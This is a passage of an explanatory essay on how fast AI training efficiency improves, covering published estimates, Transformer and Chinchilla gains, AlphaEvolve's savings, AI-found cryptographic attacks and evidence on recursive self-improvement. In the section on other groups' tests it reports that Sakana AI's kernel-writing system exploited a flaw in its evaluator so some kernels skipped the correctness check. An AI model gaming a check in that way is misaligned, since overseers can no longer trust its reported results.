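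Grace found a similar difference between measures in other technologies. Individual product features, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. A product's overall performance usually depends on many features, and a large gain in one may add little. The worst-case step count for one problem is a narrow measure, like a single product feature.

However, overall performance can jump when steady progress crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes improved gradually, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic non-stop, so ships held the record for the fastest crossing until 1919. That year, the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. People could have predicted this jump from trends in aeroplanes' range and speed, but not from past crossing records. Time limits have the same effect in computing, as with the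 mixed-integer problems that went from unsolvable to solved while solvers improved steadily on average.

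## Efficiency gains in training neural networks

Nobody can work out in advance how many steps a neural network needs to learn a task, so AI training has no equivalent of the n log n step count of a sorting algorithm. Researchers instead measure software progress by comparing how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) developers needed to reach the same capability in different years. If the compute needed falls to a third within a year, progress that year was threefold. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

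Forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some starting year. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of 2023. Its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 in 2023 terms, because a developer with 2023 methods would have needed that many operations to train an equally capable model. Anson Ho points out in a 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter that this picture is too simple, because it assumes that a better method helps equally at every amount of compute.

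### Estimates up to 2024

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained 15 image-recognition networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest entry, had fallen 44-fold. That is a halving every 16 months, or progress of 68 percent a year. The result depends heavily on the performance target. New methods look only slightly better on an easy target that old networks can reach with a little more compute, but infinitely better on a hard one that old networks might never reach. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. Their own estimate, from a statistical model of published results, was a halving every nine months (95 percent confidence interval: four to 25 months), or 2.5-fold progress a year.

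Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They used a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra weights and extra data, each growing by a fixed percentage a year. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two effects multiply. If better methods doubled both the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every eight months. Using over 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated an overall halving time of eight months, with an interval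 of about five to 14 months. At eight months, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year.

### Newer and higher estimates

More recent estimates use broader tests of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average was 0.168, using natural logarithms. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But k varied between generations of Meta's models. One generation implied fourfold progress a year and another twentyfold, because the less extra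 compute explains, the more better methods have to explain.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least compute to date. A weighted average of these trends gives 60-fold progress a year. Ho reports that the median is 16-fold and that Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, guesses 20-fold overall. Catch-up progress includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with about 3 percent of its training compute. A company building the most capable model in the world has no larger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is a better measure of how soon competitors can follow than of how fast the leaders advance.

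The table also includes a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, which Ho lists too.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025), Scher's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's personal best guess (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

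The ranges are wide mainly because there is little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so some trend lines are based on only a few models and can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less compute, which would extrapolate to 244 million-fold progress a year.

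Some of the statistical assumptions are also doubtful. The 2024 estimate assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Companies also train for the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. But most estimates miss much of the gain from post-training, the training a model gets after it learns to predict text.

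Estimates in other publications also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. A model of AI feedback in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year.

Ho finds it hard to reconcile the guess of tenfold progress a year with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Both are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

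### Testing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to account for the total gain implied by the 2024 estimate, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which measure what one component contributes by replacing it with an older version. Each experiment changed one part of a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, retrained it, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

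| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer, not after | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent, for adjusting the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09-fold |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05-fold |

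These gains did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, far less than the 3.55-fold loss that the separate ablations implied. Developers tune the parts of a network to work together, so putting one old part into a new design probably does more harm than it did in the old one. Like Bixby's totals for mixed-integer solvers, a product of separately measured gains can be much too high.

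They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for text before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for changes the experiments left out, including better datasets, raised the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap.

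### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design's results:

loss = 1.9 + A/C^α

C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. This small difference matters because halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 31,000 times for the LSTM and 1,700 times for the Transformer. A Transformer with several of its 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the improvement in the exponent came with the switch to Transformers.

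The fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs roughly (C/10^13)^0.39 times as much compute to match the loss of a Transformer that uses C operations. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent innovation, meaning one whose efficiency gain grows with compute. From the experiments, Ho cites gains of 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

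The other large scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should use much more data, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. In the version of their rule that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same increase makes the model 8 times as large and uses 12.5 times as much data. Because the two rules diverge as compute grows, switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's saves more compute at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch saves a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 9.4 at 2 × 10^23.

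The paper's totals have changed since it first appeared in November 2025. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the original version reported a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, attributing 2,700-fold to these two changes and 2.6-fold to everything else. At 2 × 10^23 operations, which the paper took as the 2025 frontier, the total was about 21,400-fold. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, attributes 91 percent of that gain to the two changes. The percentage appears to be a share of doublings, since a 21,400-fold gain is 14.4 doublings and the 2.6-fold remainder is 1.4 of them.

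A revised version, which cites work from September 2026, puts the total gain by 2023 at 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, now make up 88 percent of the gain, counted in doublings. The 22,000-fold gain that the paper set out to explain is 6.5 times the new total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

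### Extrapolating from small experiments

The main objection is that nobody has trained an LSTM at close to these scales. As Ho describes, the experiments used 10^13 to 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, but the conclusions concern runs of up to 10^23. That is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude, from experiments that took three days on eight graphics processors. The assumed 2025 frontier is also well below the real one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations.

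Extrapolating this far turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain by 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular total.

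The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, the LSTM's curve might be steeper, which would reduce the Transformer's share of the progress.

### Better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that the fast estimates largely reflect better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write new material and use AI models to generate more, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Most estimates would count these gains as "algorithmic progress" even if no algorithm changed.

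Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times more. Making both changes gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is a third of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

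These results are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the experiment leaves out the two large changes they identified. It begins in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, and Patel and Han searched for the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, which removes the effect of the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues used the same text for every model and took their figure for better data from earlier research. Together, the two studies suggest that once developers had Transformers, better data brought larger gains than further changes to the model, at least in small training runs.

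The balance between gains from better data and gains from better model design could be different in large models. Patel and Han note that small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that many changes to model design mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, a benefit that small runs don't show. On the other hand, Ho observes that capabilities rose in the year before the 2026 article without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

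A comparison of costs also points to several causes. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a program called nanochat now matches its performance for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly divides this gain into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning programs to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

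### A sudden invention with gradual gains

A steeper scaling curve resembles a better asymptotic running time. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^1.39 to reach the loss that a Transformer reaches with C operations. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers is therefore like replacing an algorithm that takes n^1.39 steps with one that takes n. The curves cross at around 10^13 operations, which an H100 processor could perform in about a hundredth of a second at full speed, so anyone training a useful language model is far above the crossover.

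Other crossovers have mattered in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy shrank a modern image Transformer until it used no more compute than a network from 1989. The shrunken Transformer performed poorly, so the newer design would not have been an improvement on 1989 computers. The comparison with classical algorithms is limited, though, because mathematicians can prove that mergesort takes about n log n steps for every n, whereas a scaling exponent is fitted to experimental results and could change at larger sizes.

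The analogy explains how one invention can look like years of steady progress. The geophysicist who tried the fast Fourier transform on 2,048 samples got the full speedup for that size at once. Developers who adopted the Transformer in 2017 also got an immediate gain, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* again estimates by extrapolation, at about 91-fold. But as they increased their training compute each year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern Transformer design that never changed would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. The same models would show no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

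Software progress would therefore have been slower without the growth in compute. Forethought uses the paper's original figures to compare the 21,400-fold gain by 2025 with only a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations throughout. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, and almost all of the smaller gain still came from the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold they expect from hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of this idea, in which capabilities eventually stop rising if compute does, however good the algorithms become.

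Scale-dependent innovations are also easy to miss in small tests. A test of the Chinchilla rule at 10^20 operations would have shown a saving of less than 20 percent, and a design could even look worse than its predecessor at small scale but better at large scale.

### Changes since 2023

The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023, and the gain from at least one later development seems to depend on scale. Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their paper treats this as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

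The clearest recent change in the trend came in 2024. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. This is only moderate evidence by itself, because their detection method also found a change in 38 percent of simulations that had none. But progress also seems to have sped up in 2024 on a separate measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

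Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably didn't start the change, because the first ones appeared several months after its estimated date. They may have helped sustain it, since every model in the study that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program can check.

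Reinforcement learning may have driven much of the progress that followed. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Nobody has published a scaling curve showing how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning depends on compute. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, because a model can't learn from rewards until it sometimes succeeds at the task.

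### Jumps in years of progress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. The table converts gains into years of progress at four possible rates, assuming that the last improvement was recent. The lowest rate is the one Patel and Han measured in small training runs.

| Gain in efficiency | At 1.57-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 6-fold | At 10-fold |
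|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 5.1 years | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100-fold | 10.2 years | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 15.3 years | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Even the rare tenfold improvement falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold is a 59,049-fold gain, more than the estimated gain from 2012 to 2023. The fast Fourier transform's 52,000-fold advantage for a million measurements would fall just short of that. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the threshold is a ten-billion-fold gain.

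Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That gain is large enough to show up in the trend, but it isn't a jump by AI Impacts' definition.

The Transformer is harder to assess because recent rates of progress include its own contribution. Its 91-fold gain at 2017 scales equals 4.1 years of progress at the threefold yearly rate, but the fair comparison is with the pace before 2017. If language models had been improving by less than about 57 percent a year, the gain was equal to more than ten years of progress. At 68 percent a year, Hernandez and Brown's rate for image recognition, it would equal 8.7 years.

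A tenfold efficiency gain would also equal more years of progress if companies stopped adding compute, because software progress would probably slow down. In Forethought's fixed-compute case, efficiency doubles every 13 months, so the gain would equal 3.6 years of progress. Whatever the rate, the gain would immediately let a company train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so getting the same benefit from more hardware would take about 1.4 years.

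## What AI systems have contributed to algorithms so far

AI systems have begun to find some efficiency gains in AI training. The best-documented gains in deployed software come from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the 48-multiplication method for four-by-four matrices in 2025. Google runs AlphaEvolve's programs in its data centres and uses them in training its Gemini models, so we can see what they save in practice.

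### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies written instructions, a working program to start from, and a separate program, called an evaluator, that scores each attempt. The system then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes.

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
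2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The computer compiles each new program, and the evaluator tests whether it is correct and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

Along with the best program so far, the database keeps other good programs of different lengths and complexity. Every small change to the best program might make it worse, in which case the search can continue from one of the others.

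Suppose the task is to multiply large matrices faster on a particular chip. Programs usually cut the matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's small, fast memory. Larger tiles require fewer transfers from main memory, but tiles that are too large don't fit. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. The evaluator can time each proposed rule for choosing tiles, so the language model doesn't need a description of the hardware.

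AlphaEvolve only works where a program can score the result. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore presents it as most useful in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where progress is easy to measure. On a set of open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

### Savings at Google

Google's scheduling software decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. A poor choice can leave a machine with free processors but no free memory, so no other job fits on it and the processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that scores how well a job suits each machine. According to Google Cloud, the formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.

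AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for dividing the matrices into tiles, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with this rule than with rules designed by human experts. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

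A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast finishes in about 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of the whole training run, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5 percent of it, so even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved no more than about 5 percent.

If software progress is threefold a year, a 1 percent saving is worth about three days of progress, and matching that rate would take about 109 such savings a year. The new kernel doesn't strictly count as software progress, because it performs the same operations faster rather than reducing the number needed, but it still saves money for a company paying for the chips.

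A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported further gains, including one in Spanner, Google's database system. Spanner collects new entries in batches and later merges them into bigger files. Each merge rewrites old entries, so storing one new entry can mean writing several times as much data. AlphaEvolve found better rules for when to merge, which cut this extra writing by 20 percent. Its work also suggested changes to compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9 percent.

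The largest gain came from a customer, the payments company Klarna, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. That equals about seven and a half months of progress at a rate of threefold a year. Google's kernel experts had probably left less room for improvement in their own code than Klarna's engineers had, which would fit the general pattern that untuned code gains most. Google sells AlphaEvolve to businesses and has an interest in reporting its successes, so these examples are unlikely to be typical.

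### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have built open-source versions of the same loop. Audrey Cheng and colleagues used one in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) to improve several kinds of systems software, and reported speedups of up to fivefold over the best human designs. The fivefold speedup was in a program that decides how to spread a mixture-of-experts model over many processors, copying the busiest parts of the model onto several processors so that no single one holds up the rest. Making that decision five times faster doesn't make the model itself run five times faster.

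Writing kernels for graphics processors is a harder test because the standard libraries are already fast. *KernelBench* (2025) tested language models on 250 such tasks. The best models matched the speed of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, in fewer than 20 percent of them. Those models are nearly two years old, so their successors have probably done much better.

The evaluator can also be wrong. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. The company later acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test program, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scores will tend to find such flaws. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes running each candidate in an isolated environment with strict limits on time and memory.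 This precaution stops a program from interfering with the rest of the system, but it doesn't correct a badly designed score.

### Breaking a signature scheme

Cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A better algorithm for one of these problems is therefore an attack, and researchers can often test an attack by using it to recover a secret key.

HAWK is a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on it in July. An unreleased Claude model had developed and checked the attack over about 60 hours, using several agents at once. The table shows the estimated work needed to recover a key, as The Hacker News (2026) reported it. The estimates for the two larger versions count logic gates, so they are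 not directly comparable with the estimate for the smallest.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million-fold |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion-fold |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 10^32-fold |

This made the attack on the smallest version much faster, and people can run it at that size. If each unit of work took a billionth of a second, the old attack would take 585 years and the new one less than five minutes. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. At a billion billion gates a second, an attack on HAWK-512 would take about 10 million years.

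The new attack takes exponential time, like the old one, so in Sherry and Thompson's survey it would count as no gain. It affected no system in use, and Anthropic said that it doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. The company's other finding in July was an improved attack on AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works only on a version with fewer rounds than the real cipher.

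### The attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a more general result about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is the basis of the main US standards for encryption that quantum computers can't break.

Lattice cryptography hides a secret by adding small errors to equations. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers x = 3 and y = 5, and we keep only remainders after division by 17. Then 4x + 7y is 47, which leaves 13, and 9x + 2y is 37, which leaves 3. We add 1 to the first result and subtract 1 from the second, then publish the equations with 14 and 2 on the right-hand sides. Anyone who ignores the errors and solves the equations gets x = 5 and y = 4, which is wrong. Recovering the secret from equations like these is called the learning with errors problem. An attacker could solve this example by trying every pair,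 but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret when there are several hundred unknowns.

Without the errors, the possible right-hand sides form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding the secret means finding the lattice point closest to the published numbers.

A table of equations with hundreds of unknowns takes up a lot of space, so the standards use tables with a pattern. In ML-KEM, the standard for exchanging encryption keys, the table is made of 256-by-256 blocks. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, with the number that falls off the end moved to the front and its sign reversed. A block can therefore be stored as 256 numbers instead of 65,536. The pattern also lets programs multiply by a block using a relative of the fast Fourier transform.

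The most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat patterned lattices like any others, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern but needs a quantum computer. It takes n^O(log n) steps for blocks of size n and a fixed number of components, k. Theorists call this quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows with n, but only logarithmically.

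If the hidden multiplier in the exponent is 1, the formula gives 2^64 steps at n = 256, where log n is 8. Doubling n to 512 gives 2^81, and doubling it again gives 2^100. With an exponential attack that also started at 2^64, the same two doublings would give 2^128 and 2^256. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

### Why the standards still hold

The real multiplier is far from 1. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. The panel wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the matching standard for signatures. With n = 256, the exponent must therefore be more than 15 times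 the 64 in the simplified formula. The panel calls the attack "galactic". The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, though they too are far beyond practical reach.

The standards also add security in the way that slows this attack most. To get more security from ML-KEM, designers keep n at 256 and raise the number of components, k, from two to three or four. The attack's running time is n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) is some fixed power of k or a sum of such powers, so adding components increases the exponent. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Scott Aaronson's view that the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the poly(k) part of the formula.

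CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. That seems likely, since cryptographers have had little time to explore the line of attack the algorithm opens. Others quickly improved Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm and the first of that autumn's new Fourier transforms, but both remained useless in practice. A better lattice attack could likewise still be far from a threat.

Anthropic found no better attack on these systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without a pattern. Some of its other results strengthen the case for patternless lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for them, and recommends that organizations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and make each part of their encryption easy to replace.

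### Undisclosed weaknesses in current encryption

Two days later, the NSA and two other agencies warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed other findings, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have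 always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

The public doesn't know how large these advances are. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards, or explained whether the discoveries break them completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a 3 December statement from the standards agency NIST (2026) doesn't name any algorithms either, although NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods.

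Outsiders have tried to work out what the discovery is from the NSA's instructions. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery is probably an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve methods protect many web connections. But the NSA doesn't say in its guidance that any method on its list is broken, and it doesn't currently approve any of them for classified systems, so their inclusion is weak evidence of a new flaw.

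According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier also heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. If a new algorithm took 2^100 steps, it would be about 270 million times faster and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. The warnings are therefore compatible with an enormous speedup that nobody can yet use, and with a smaller gap between theory and practice than in the other results of that autumn.

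### Has AI development sped up?

In about two months of autumn 2026, AI systems lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved L = BPL. If AI development had accelerated in the same way, the change should have been visible.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

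About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12 percent had been 12 percent of all the work and now took no time, and nothing else got faster, development would speed up by only 14 percent. AI presumably also saves time on the changes that people steer, but writing code is only one part of building a model.

A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this self-improvement to a faster release schedule.

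Both statements can be true, because AI could contribute a large share of the progress while the total rate stays the same, for example if each further gain takes more work than the last. More frequent model releases don't show faster progress either, since a company can split the same yearly gain among two models or four. The October report is better evidence about pace because it is based on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had contributed. But an index that covers past models would be slow to show a change that began in the autumn.

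For OpenAI and Anthropic, the public evidence is less direct. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Google DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals predicted in August that recursive self-improvement would arrive in 2027 or 2028, according to the Chinese news report by 鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Their forecast implies that neither thought it had fully arrived. Anthropic's figure of 60 hours for the HAWK attack measures one cryptography project, not how fast the company's models improve.

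At the same event, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said that current technology was far from letting a model redesign its whole architecture by itself. Companies already used models to help design parts of other models, which Sekhon compared to using steam engines to build better steam engines. He called recursive self-improvement the central investment case for the industry's spending. Google alone was spending about $200 billion in 2026 on AI data centres and related equipment, and Sekhon acknowledged that AI revenue didn't yet support that level of spending. Executives therefore have a reason to emphasize signs that recursive self-improvement is working.

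### Why theory moved first

Mathematical proofs suit the same loop of proposing and testing candidates that AlphaEvolve uses for kernels, because Lean can check them automatically without anyone building or running anything large. A new training method has no such check, so developers have to train a model with it and see how well the model performs, often at large scale because small tests can mislead.

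A company could run a great many searches for theorems with the compute needed for one full test of a new training method. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with separate 3-SAT algorithms, and Claude produced 14 million tokens in finding the core of Anthropic's. A language model performs about two operations per active weight for each token, so if Claude used a trillion weights for each token, the successful search took about 3 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly three times as many as the largest of Patel and Han's small training runs. A training run of 10^26 operations would use more than three million times as much compute as the search.

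Theorists also count an algorithm that improves an exponent as a breakthrough even if it only becomes faster on inputs larger than any that could exist. A new kernel, by contrast, has to beat code that specialists have tuned for years, and it can't exceed the top speed of the chip. If the old kernel already reached 60 percent of that speed, the new one could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

The HAWK attack suggests that easy, automatic checking matters more than whether a problem is theoretical. A program can test an attack by generating a key and trying to recover it, and the attack on the smallest version of HAWK achieved a large gain at a practical size. Kernels are also easy to check, but they leave much less room for improvement. Where a problem is easy to check and few specialists have worked on it, AI systems may find large practical gains sooner than the record from Google's data centres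 suggests.

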